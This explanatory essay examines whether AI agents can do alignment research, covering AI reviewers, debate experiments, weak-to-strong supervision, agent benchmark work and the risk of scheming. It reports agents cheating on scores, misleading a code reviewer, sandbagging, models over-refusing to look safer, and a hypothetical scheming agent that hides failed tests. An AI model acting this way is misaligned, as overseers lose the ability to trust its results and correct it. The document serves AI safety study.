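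Even complete records may not help reviewers notice what an agent should have tried but didn't. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research agenda, contrasts work toward a fixed goal with exploratory work, where reviewers need to know which paths the agents abandoned and why. An early mistake also becomes harder to trace as exploratory research goes on. The agenda reports that researchers who manage only a handful of agents already miss some of the agents' cheating.

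### Reviewing with AI help

AI systems can find many errors that people miss. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, then ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The worst system caught 30 of the errors and the best caught 71. Together they caught 93, because they tended to miss different ones. The remaining seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake.

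A catch rate of 93% would be just good enough in the example of the 1,000 results. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the combined complaints of every system may include many. Sorting the real errors from the false alarms may again require expertise. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 possible mistakes that a checker based on GPT-5 had found in published AI papers, and they confirmed 263, so about one complaint in six was wrong. The checker looked for objective mistakes, which are probably the easiest kind for people to confirm.

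AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine learning papers. Two freely available models designed to review machine learning papers found less than 3% in either field.

AI reviewers can also be too generous. The automated reviewer in *FARS* gave the papers an average of 5.0, while the experts gave them 3.2. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers under some conditions.

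More reviewers don't necessarily solve the problem. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a panel of nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that it was worth about two independent votes. Litvak's systems did better together partly because an error counted as caught if any one of them found it. On a panel that votes, the other judges can outvote the one that noticed an error. It would therefore be safer to have AI reviewers list possible faults than vote on whether a paper is sound, provided that people have time to check them.

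### Trials of debate

Debate is meant for judges who know much less than the AI. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in experiments with 507 people recruited online. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements, one true in each pair, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the development. In the main experiment, each person chose a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite sides, and chose again.

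The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned it, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The best result, 65.3%, came from combining several people's choices after a debate and giving more weight to the confident ones. Letting people discuss the question among themselves did not improve accuracy.

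Debate helped, but people were right only 61.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 75.0% when people were at least 85% confident, but nearly three-quarters of judgements fell below that threshold. Developers could perhaps treat those judgements as unresolved and investigate further. The experiment was a modest test of debate, since the debaters had no training for the task and each turn was at most 100 words long.

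The results for AI judges were mixed. With no beliefs planted in them beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. How well AI judges perform matters because people could not judge every debate if thousands of agents were doing research.

Earlier trials had similar results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who was wrong half the time, and that human judges often went wrong because the adviser had obscured the evidence. But Carro and colleagues note that judges have not consistently done better with debate than alone, unless the debaters had information the judges lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Engels and colleagues of four games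 that imitate oversight. Debate did best, but in every game overseers succeeded less often as the system they oversaw became stronger.

Repeated checks could make up for some of this weakness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If those rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim passes one round at most 30% of the time and three independent rounds at most 2.7% of the time. But someone fooled by an argument once may well be fooled by it again, so the rounds might not be independent.

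### Judging the AI that did the work

People can rely on a formal proof no matter who wrote it, although it can't show that the theorem describes the real system.

Most other checks depend on assumptions about the author. A detective may believe an alibi because the suspect probably couldn't have invented so many consistent details. A manager's code review may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs the programmer has hidden. The review is still adequate if the manager has good reason to think the programmer isn't hiding any. People often have this kind of evidence about their colleagues, but Carlsmith thinks it may be harder to get about AI systems.

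People can get some evidence about whether to trust an AI on work they cannot grade by studying how it behaves as tasks become harder. Suppose people can grade physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. This test would reveal an AI whose skill or honesty declines as problems get harder, but it would miss a change that begins only at level 3, which might happen because people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones there.

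People could also inspect the model's internals. If they could see what the model was trying to do, they would know whether it was doing its best, even if they couldn't follow its work. Tools that only ruled out some kinds of deception would help too. But neither kind of tool would show that the work was correct, because a model can do its best and still make mistakes.

In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI agents' research process looked honest, but their papers were poor. The team read the agents' logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to improve their papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. The agents also dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

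### Clymer's reply to "garbage in, garbage out"

Josh Clymer, who also wrote *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, replied to Wentworth and Yudkowsky in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). Their objection, which he calls "garbage-in, garbage-out", is that an AI trained on people's judgements will repeat people's mistakes. To show how hard such judgements can be, he recalls that people who followed Yudkowsky's 2021 debate with Christiano about how quickly AI would become powerful often could not tell who was right.

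Clymer's answer develops his earlier suggestion that people can reward good reasoning without knowing the right conclusion. Developers would give agents research questions and grade them on whether they responded to evidence and identified what was still uncertain. To avoid rewarding agents for agreeing with the graders, developers would choose questions on which the graders had no strong opinions. For example, Clymer suggests asking how student loan policies affect university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal.

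Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions. They would consult the group on important decisions, such as whether to release a model. The agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate the question and return a joint answer.

Before relying on that answer, developers would test the method. They could withhold all training data from after 2020 and see whether the agents made better forecasts than people. They could also see how much of the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 the agents rediscovered.

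The plan assumes that graders can tell good reasoning from reasoning that only looks good. This is easier on neutral questions, because anyone qualified to grade an argument about alignment probably has opinions about alignment. But a neutral question, such as one about student loans, has little in common with the question of whether a model is scheming. The more developers rely on neutral questions to avoid bias, the more they depend on the model's good reasoning habits carrying over to alignment research.

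Those habits must also carry over from questions people can grade to questions they can't. Clymer has a good argument that ability will carry over, at least in catastrophically dangerous systems. An AI that can't manage long, complex tasks isn't yet that dangerous, so developers should assume that a dangerous one can. But it might not report its findings honestly. An agent trained this way may have learned to make its reasoning look reasonable to people, which could lead it away from the truth on harder questions.

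Clymer accepts that this may happen by default. He expects honest reporting to carry over only if the agents start out and remain "not egregiously misaligned", meaning that they mostly do their work in earnest, as people do. The agents might help by monitoring one another, but developers would still need separate research to rule out serious misalignment.

One commenter replied that the worry about AI "slop" is about subtly flawed work that is hard to tell from good work. Clymer answered that agents trained to find such faults would find them, as long as people could identify the agents' subtle mistakes. This doesn't help with mistakes that people never identify, which are the ones that worry Wentworth and Yudkowsky. Another objection was that an agent could tell when it was doing original research that nobody knew how to grade. Preventing this would mean withholding so much knowledge from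 the agent that it might be of little use for many kinds of research.

The test on later research is the most persuasive part of the plan, because it would give developers evidence before they had to trust the agents. Kirgis and colleagues ran something like a two-question version of it, and the agents failed. Better agents may pass. That would show they can reach conclusions that people recognise as right on seeing them, but not how they would perform when people can't recognise the right answer.

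Clymer also sets a lower standard than the one at the start of this section. He asks only that the agents reach better conclusions than people would have reached without them. This standard is sensible if a decision can't wait, but if developers can postpone a release, advice better than their own judgment may still not be good enough to act on.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Kirgis and colleagues' method would need two changes to test the disputed point directly. First, the graders should see good papers as well as bad ones, so that they can't do well by rejecting everything. The original authors' papers could serve as the good ones, with the authorship hidden. Second, researchers from neighbouring fields should also grade all the papers, some alone and others with help from AI reviewers or a debate. The experimenters would then compare these researchers' verdicts with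 those of the original authors.

If outsiders with AI help nearly always agreed with the authors, and kept agreeing as the agents improved, this would strongly support Carlsmith's optimism about empirical research. If they did little better than the participants in the debate experiment, developers would have good reason to follow Wentworth's advice and build up their own expertise first.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the original. To be 95% confident that outsiders catch at least 91% of bad papers, experimenters would need to see them catch 32 out of 32. On a budget of $3,000 per agent, running the agents would cost about $96,000, plus the cost of processors. Expert time would be harder to find, because each paper needs a specialist who has worked on the same question and can spend days on the review.

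People's judgement of conceptual research is harder to test, because the original paper may be wrong too. Experimenters could collect competing predictions about how the next model will behave, along with the arguments for each. They could then ask people to choose between the predictions, with and without AI help, before anyone tests that model. With enough predictions, this would show whether the help improves people's judgement of arguments. The method would not cover predictions about what a system will do once it can cause serious harm.

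## What AI researchers achieved on alignment problems with a score

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did poorly on open-ended questions, where they had no score to check their ideas against. In two experiments published in 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave agents alignment problems where a program could score every attempt. These agents did much better, scoring well above the human researchers they were compared with.

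For this success to matter much elsewhere, a training method that raises a score must also improve the behaviour the score is meant to measure, including in situations nobody tested. An agent that finds such methods must also do good work on problems that have no score. Most of the evidence from the two experiments is about the training methods.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The first experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a more capable model using only a less capable model's judgements. Burns and colleagues studied this in 2023 as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves, with the weaker model in the role of the people. The researchers know the correct answers and hide them from both models, so they can measure how well the supervision works.

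Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model's judgements. "Ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A student accuracy of 64.6% recovers 4.6 of the 20 points between them, which is a PGR of 0.23. A student accuracy of 79.4% gives a PGR of 0.97.

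A student that copied its teacher perfectly would score 0, because it would copy the mistakes too. To score higher, it has to disregard some of the teacher's answers without being told which are wrong. This is possible because the student, the stronger model, has already learned a good deal from its earlier training.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher and student were small, freely available Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so a training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the Qwen models had to decide which of two chatbot replies was better.

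Each agent had its own computing environment, which contained none of the correct answers. It could send its student's predictions to a server, which returned the PGR, and it could share findings and code with the other agents. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking at the model's internals or changing how much weight each training example received, and let the agents decide everything else.

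Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who tuned known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also worked far longer than the 112 hours that two people would put in working eight hours a day for a week. But agent time cost only $22 an hour, including computing, so a company could buy much more of it.

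The starting suggestions helped a great deal. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) they still reached almost three times the human PGR. A fixed workflow made the agents perform worse. Without one, they often tested an assumption with a small experiment before starting a full training run, which the workflow didn't allow.

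### How one of the methods works

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, the best of which had a PGR of 0.93. Given many pairs of replies and the teacher's unreliable verdicts, it works as follows:

1. The program shows the strong model each pair twice, once in each order, and records the activity inside the network. It looks for a signal that reverses when the replies change places. The signal doesn't reveal which direction means "better", so the program chooses the direction that agrees with the teacher on most pairs.
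2. It compares this signal with the teacher's verdict on each pair. If they agree, it is more likely to use the pair for training. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so it seldom uses the pair.
3. It trains the strong model on the chosen pairs, in both orders.
4. It tries small random changes to the trained model and favours those that make the answers more confident and more consistent. For example, a model that gives a reply an 80% chance of being better when it comes first should also give it 80% when it comes second.
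5. It repeats the process from 16 random starting points and averages the answers, leaving out the most extreme.

None of these steps uses a correct answer. The method mostly draws out knowledge already in the strong model, and that model can be confident and consistent but wrong. For example, a model that always favored the longer reply would give the same verdict whichever order the replies appeared in. If the teacher also favored longer replies, nothing in the method would correct the mistake.

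### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues applied two of the leading methods to new tasks: judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem or a piece of code was correct. The researchers could adjust settings but not change the methods. The top method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the best human result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

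They also tried a different method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. This method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment. It treats the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence and combines them with the strong model's own predictions using Bayes' rule.

Suppose the strong model thinks there is a 70% chance that reply A is better. The teacher chooses B, and the program estimates that the teacher is right about 60% of pairs like this one. The new probability that A is better is:

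(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 61%

The program therefore still rates A higher, despite the teacher's output. It trains the strong model on many such estimates, then uses the trained model's predictions to improve the estimates.

On Claude Sonnet 4, the method raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's own judgments of these replies were too close to 50% to correct many of the teacher's mistakes. If the strong model in the example had given A only a 51% chance, the result would have been about 41%, and the teacher's verdict would have stood. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting these judgments was too crude, because the model had to choose A or B without reasoning first.

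The technical account by Wen and colleagues shows that the method that failed in production was the one that scored 0.78, not the one that scored 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed, and Anthropic also called the method it tried the "most effective" one. The trial is therefore a warning about methods developed on small models, but it is not evidence of how the 0.97 method would perform at production scale.

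### Shortcuts that pass a held-out test

The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also learned to recognise which AI model had written a program, because some models' programs were correct more often. Other agents trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest, or used the server's replies to work out the correct answers to a few test examples.

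None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they changed the environment to prevent them, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions worked only if the limit was very strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it found and disqualified the offending entries, but does not say how many there were in this experiment.

For each task, Wen and colleagues held back a test set of problems that were harder or came from other sources, to catch methods that worked only on familiar examples. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well on the held-out problems, because these contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore recommend trying the methods on entirely new datasets and using several kinds of task from the start.

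The main test was also less independent than its name suggests, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and see their scores. They could therefore choose methods that happened to suit the test. If repeated training of the same method gave accuracies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 100 runs would be about 2.5 points above the average. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 80%, this would add about 0.125 to the PGR.

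Luck of that size could decide which of the leading methods ranked first, but it could not raise a score from 0.23 to 0.97. Repeatedly training new models from the old ones that scored highest by luck might produce a larger false gain. The top method also scored 0.94 on mathematics, which is better evidence that it works because the agents had developed it on another task.

### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

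In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing benchmarks measured. For each kind, they picked a small open model, with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it could not revise the paper after seeing the result. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A separate program scored each trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see.

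The score for each kind of misbehaviour combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which for n benchmarks is:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

An ordinary average would let an agent neglect a difficult benchmark. Suppose one method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, while another closes 50% on all three. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 63% to 50%, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 50% to 43%. Under the geometric mean, a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

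Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August version of the paper, reported these results:

| Misbehaviour | What the model does | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Gap closed by the best eligible human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 51% |
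| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% | 2% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% | No ideas submitted |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% | 0% |
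| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | No ideas submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | No ideas submitted |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

Eligible methods had to leave the model's general abilities intact, which the team checked with tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. These tests could miss drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, and on five kinds of misbehaviour the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. In August the team wrote that the methods preserved general capability. In the later version, it wrote that they "largely" preserved it, dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the title's claim to "well-characterized" failures.

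### How far the improvements carried over

For each kind of misbehaviour, the team hid one benchmark from the agents. On each of these ten hidden benchmarks, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks did better than the untrained model. The selected methods also worked when the team used them to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

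These results are encouraging, but the team chose each held-out benchmark to test for the same cause of misbehaviour in new circumstances. For deception, the agents worked on parts of the MASK benchmark where the situation pressures the model to lie, and the held-out benchmark gave models other incentives to deceive. Neither covered models that lie because they were told to, which Chen and colleagues regard as a different mechanism that may need a different fix. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark was another set of games from the same collection.

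Agents needed to work on several benchmarks at once to find methods that generalized. When Chen and colleagues had agents reduce prompt injection using only one benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and widened the gap on a third by 11.9%. The team then repeated the test with jailbreaks, giving each of three groups of agents a different benchmark. Every group improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero.

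This is the clearest evidence in either experiment that a large gain on one benchmark can come with almost no improvement on others. Without the other benchmarks, the team might have announced that it had solved most of the prompt injection problem. The team also found that the result depended on which benchmark the agents used, in ways that were hard to predict.

The hardest test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations meant to provoke misbehaviour and talks to the model under test. Another AI grades the worst thing the model does, from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents had not trained for these audits, and the team didn't use the audit scores to choose the winning methods. The trained models got safer scores than the untrained ones on almost every kind of misbehaviour, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

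The amount of improvement varied a great deal. In three-turn audits for prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect 1. For deception it fell from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28% of the way. The benchmark scores for the two problems were almost the same, 79% and 82%, so someone who saw only those would have thought the problems were about equally close to being solved. The audits count the worst moment in each conversation, so their percentages are not strictly comparable with those from the benchmarks.

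In both cases, a method from the middle of the rankings did as well or nearly as well as the winner in the audits, so the agents' later progress on the benchmarks brought little further improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have already learned all they could from the benchmarks, or that such small models could not become much safer. They tested only four methods for each problem, so they don't claim to know the reason.

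### Scoring well by refusing

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they had twelve agents spend a week improving ten audit scores together on a model with 32 billion parameters. These scores partly differed from the earlier ten and included self-harm and child safety. The researchers rejected any trained model that refused harmless requests measurably more than the original did.

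The highest-scoring model, at 48.0 out of 100, failed this check. The best model to pass scored 21.6. Of the 73 models the team rejected, 69 had come to refuse too readily. A second run, on a model with 72 billion parameters, produced similar results.

The team had installed the check because it expected this problem. Without the check, the team would have chosen a model that scored more than twice as well but was less helpful. The team would have had no check for a side effect it didn't expect, and it acknowledges that its methods may have damaged abilities it didn't measure.

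### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten kinds. The team then implemented every idea and trained a model with it three times.

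The agents' best method won on all seven. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the processors, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores, so it probably includes some luck. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

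On deception, the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on which results are compared. Anthropic announced that its agents had closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, and that six human proposals had closed 20% on average. This compares the agents' best of many attempts in each run with the average human first attempt. The best human idea that passed the check on general abilities closed 51%, and another closed 68% but failed the check.

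The best human idea for the deception problem was also similar to the agents' winning method. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without it. The agents added, among other things, pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting whatever it read.

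The agents' advantage may have come more from repeated attempts than from better first ideas. On jailbreaks, the agents took 14.5 hours to beat the best of seven human ideas. In a fairer test, people would see their scores and could revise their methods as often as the agents could. But that test would be expensive, and being able to try 150 methods cheaply is a real advantage when a program can score them.

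Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their scores in a comparison of 30 runs that began with one of the submitted ideas and 30 that didn't. Both groups could still use human research, because all the agents had read the same survey of it. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods relied on one published technique. In a single trial without internet access, removing the survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, though differences between runs could account for that.

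### Cheating and the safeguards against it

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the records that Sonnet 5 had flagged, and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4% of the total:

- in 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method and hoped for a luckier score;
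- in 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark;
- in 8, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules.

Some cases involved more than one kind. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The team reported none of the 39 as a winner.

Cheating was harder in this experiment than in the first. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they never handled the test examples. The operating system also prevented them from reading the held-out data. The reviewer checked the code before training, and the scoring program accepted only approved code. These measures make it unlikely that an agent copied the answers.

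They provide less assurance about other kinds of cheating. The 2.4% is the rate of detected cheating, and the team didn't know the true rate. Opus 4.8 reviewed only what Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the figure leaves out anything Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal intentions to cheat in its reasoning, but says future models might not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

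None of the safeguards could show that a benchmark measured the right thing. The audits helped because they used new situations, but both the auditor and the judge were Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an audit by people or by another company's model would be a useful addition. No outside group seems to have published a replication of either experiment yet, although the code for both is public.

### What a good score justifies

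A good score that holds up on new tests justifies the fairly narrow claim that a method reduces a particular kind of misbehaviour in models like those tested. This is useful to a developer with a known problem, who could have agents search for methods and then test the best few on its own model. Chen and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

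A score does not justify the claim that a model is aligned, even if it is high on every benchmark. Some misbehaviour is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, and the agents then have nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether their gains would survive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before using a method early in a model's training. (They did have a weaker Claude model train an early version of a stronger one, again measuring only ten kinds of misbehaviour.)

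Researchers can also measure the wrong thing without any held-out test revealing it. A commenter on the summary by Bowkis and colleagues gives the example of aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while the autopilot worked exactly as specified. More tests against the specification would not have helped. Researchers from another field, who studied how pilots misunderstood the automation, had to point out what was missing.

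There is also little reason yet to expect agents that do well with a score to do well without one. Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor research judgement by trying a very large number of ideas. That was possible in these experiments because a program identified the best of 150 methods. Without such a program, the agents would have trouble identifying the best idea, which is also the difficulty with Leike's plan to pick the best of a million ideas. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues judged their own ideas poorly.

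Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong supervision will eventually help with this. If agents found a method that worked on many kinds of task, people could act as the weak teachers and use it to train better agents for fuzzy research, such as planning a project. But nobody can calculate the PGR on a task without correct answers, so developers would have to trust the method based on its results on other tasks. So far, one leading method has worked on mathematics but made results worse on code.

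Humans may also make different kinds of errors from the small model. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about tasks on which people are systematically wrong, and a method that relies on agreement between teacher and student will keep any mistake they both make. Researchers could test for this in the existing set-up by giving the teacher a consistent bias that the strong model shares, such as a preference for longer replies. They could then check whether the agents still find a method that recovers the gap on examples where the bias leads to the wrong answer.

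## Whether the AI's motives can be trusted with the work

An agent's motives matter fairly little when a program scores every attempt, but people have to rely more on the agent itself when nobody can score the research. "Motive" here means what an agent's behaviour consistently aims at, and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings.

Suppose developers ask an agent whether a new model deceives its users. The agent runs 200 tests. Half of them crash, and the rest show no deception.

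An agent making an honest effort reports the crashes. It may still draw the wrong conclusion, but it isn't trying to hide anything, so its mistakes occur where its understanding fails.

An agent that cares only about appearing successful, and not about whether the new model is safe, may report that it ran 200 tests and found no deception, without mentioning that some of the tests crashed. It would mention the crashes if it expected someone to read the logs.

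A scheming agent might want the new model released, perhaps because it shares a goal with the model. It could repair the crashed tests and then choose 200 that it knows the model will pass. Someone checking the logs would find nothing wrong with the agent's report. Such an agent fails the incentive test that Soares and Fallenstein proposed in 2014.

### Why scheming raises the standard of proof

In the earlier example of 1,000 results, reviewers had to catch at least 91 of the 100 wrong ones. Even if they can do that when the agents are honest, a scheming agent that knew which kinds of error the reviewers miss could make only those kinds, and they would catch almost none. A catch rate measured on honest mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how much sabotage reviewers would catch.

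Carlsmith compares checking an AI's alignment research with reviewing an employee's work. A manager who worries about carelessness, or about an employee angling for a good review, can use ordinary checks, but one who suspects the employee wants the company to fail needs much stricter ones. An AI that wants to sabotage the research can plan for its work to look sound long after the project ends, and can pass tests that would expose an AI that only wanted approval. For example, researchers could reward a model for admitting that it would cheat. A model that wanted the reward would admit it, but a saboteur would have a reason not to.

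*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that models can do deliberately poor safety research without reviewers noticing. People have a good record of evaluating physics and biology, but physicists and biologists have rarely had colleagues who were trying to ruin the field.

Sandbagging is a separate problem, because even perfect reviewers can judge only what an agent submits. If an agent finds a method that removes 90% of a model's deception but submits one that removes 40%, reviewers can confirm the 40% figure and will find no error in the report.

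### From research ability to unwanted goals

Some people think that any AI good enough to do this research would probably have goals its developers didn't intend. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, a report from MIRI, make the most detailed case. They are concerned with AI systems that could do research on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer, and they expect useful alignment research to be similarly hard. Their argument runs as follows:

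1. People can describe such a project only by its outcome, because nobody knows in advance which steps will lead there.
2. The project will run into many obstacles that nobody foresaw. An agent can't memorise a response to each, so it has to work out on the spot what will still lead to the outcome. It will therefore behave as if it is pursuing outcomes.
3. The agent will have to learn facts and skills that it didn't have at the end of its training, and it will have to choose most of them itself. It will therefore change as it works.
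4. Developers train an agent by rewarding its behaviour, and many different goals lead to the same behaviour in training. The agent will probably end up with one that the developers didn't intend, which will show only in new situations.

Barnett and Gillen define an outcome goal using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells an observer about another:

MI(actions; success | later state of the world) ≤ ε

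Here ε is very small, so once an observer knows the outcome, knowing what the agent did adds almost nothing about whether it succeeded. "Remove the cancer cells and leave the patient unharmed" is a goal of this kind. "Follow this cake recipe exactly" isn't, because a different method could produce an identical cake.

They give two examples of the fourth step. In the first, an AI learns to solve puzzles, and developers punish it whenever it tampers with the program that checks its answers. The AI might become averse to tampering, or it might come to believe, falsely, that tampering doesn't work. It would behave the same way in either case until it discovered that the belief was false. In the second, an AI that learns to run a factory might come to value influence over the employees for its own sake, because influence always helped it run the factory well.

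### How well the argument holds up

Some recent evidence supports the first two steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported on a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught, so the company paused access to it. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, says this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. He says it completed its assigned task by getting around its instructions and restrictions.

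So at least one system that could do original research also treated some restrictions as obstacles. But it was pursuing its assigned task in a way its developers didn't want, whereas Barnett and Gillen's conclusion requires an AI with unwanted goals of its own.

The argument also applies only to very large projects. Barnett and Gillen accept that an AI can be useful and safe on smaller tasks, such as writing fairly simple code, though they doubt that such an AI could speed up research dramatically. The agents that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour ran short experiments on problems that people had chosen. Carlsmith thinks much more of the work could be done this way. A research field can have a long-term aim without each AI in it having one, and an agent that studies the inside of a network may not need to know much about its own situation.

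Someone would still have to combine the pieces. If people do that, Barnett and Gillen expect the research to go not much faster than people can understand it. If an AI does it, their argument applies to that AI.

The fourth step seems the weakest. Many goals fit the training, but this doesn't show that the intended one is unlikely. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, yet a program that prefers simple curves will often predict the eleventh point well. Barnett and Gillen acknowledge that training should produce simple goals more reliably than complex ones, where "simple" depends on the training method. Nobody knows whether "do what these people intend" is simple in this sense. Barnett and Gillen also say that their report probably contains mistakes, and that some of these could change its conclusions dramatically.

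Carlsmith discusses a stronger version of the view, "if science then scheming", which holds that any AI doing serious science at the level of the best people would scheme by default. He points out that this view makes strong predictions about how much science people can do with AIs that don't scheme. Good research from an AI that shows no sign of scheming should therefore be evidence against the view, but only weak evidence, since a competent schemer wouldn't show any signs either.

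### Carlsmith's three hopes

Carlsmith's most optimistic possibility is that the first AIs able to do this research won't be schemers. In April 2025 he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. If developers soon build models that can do human-level research, using similar training and designs, those models may also be unlikely to scheme.

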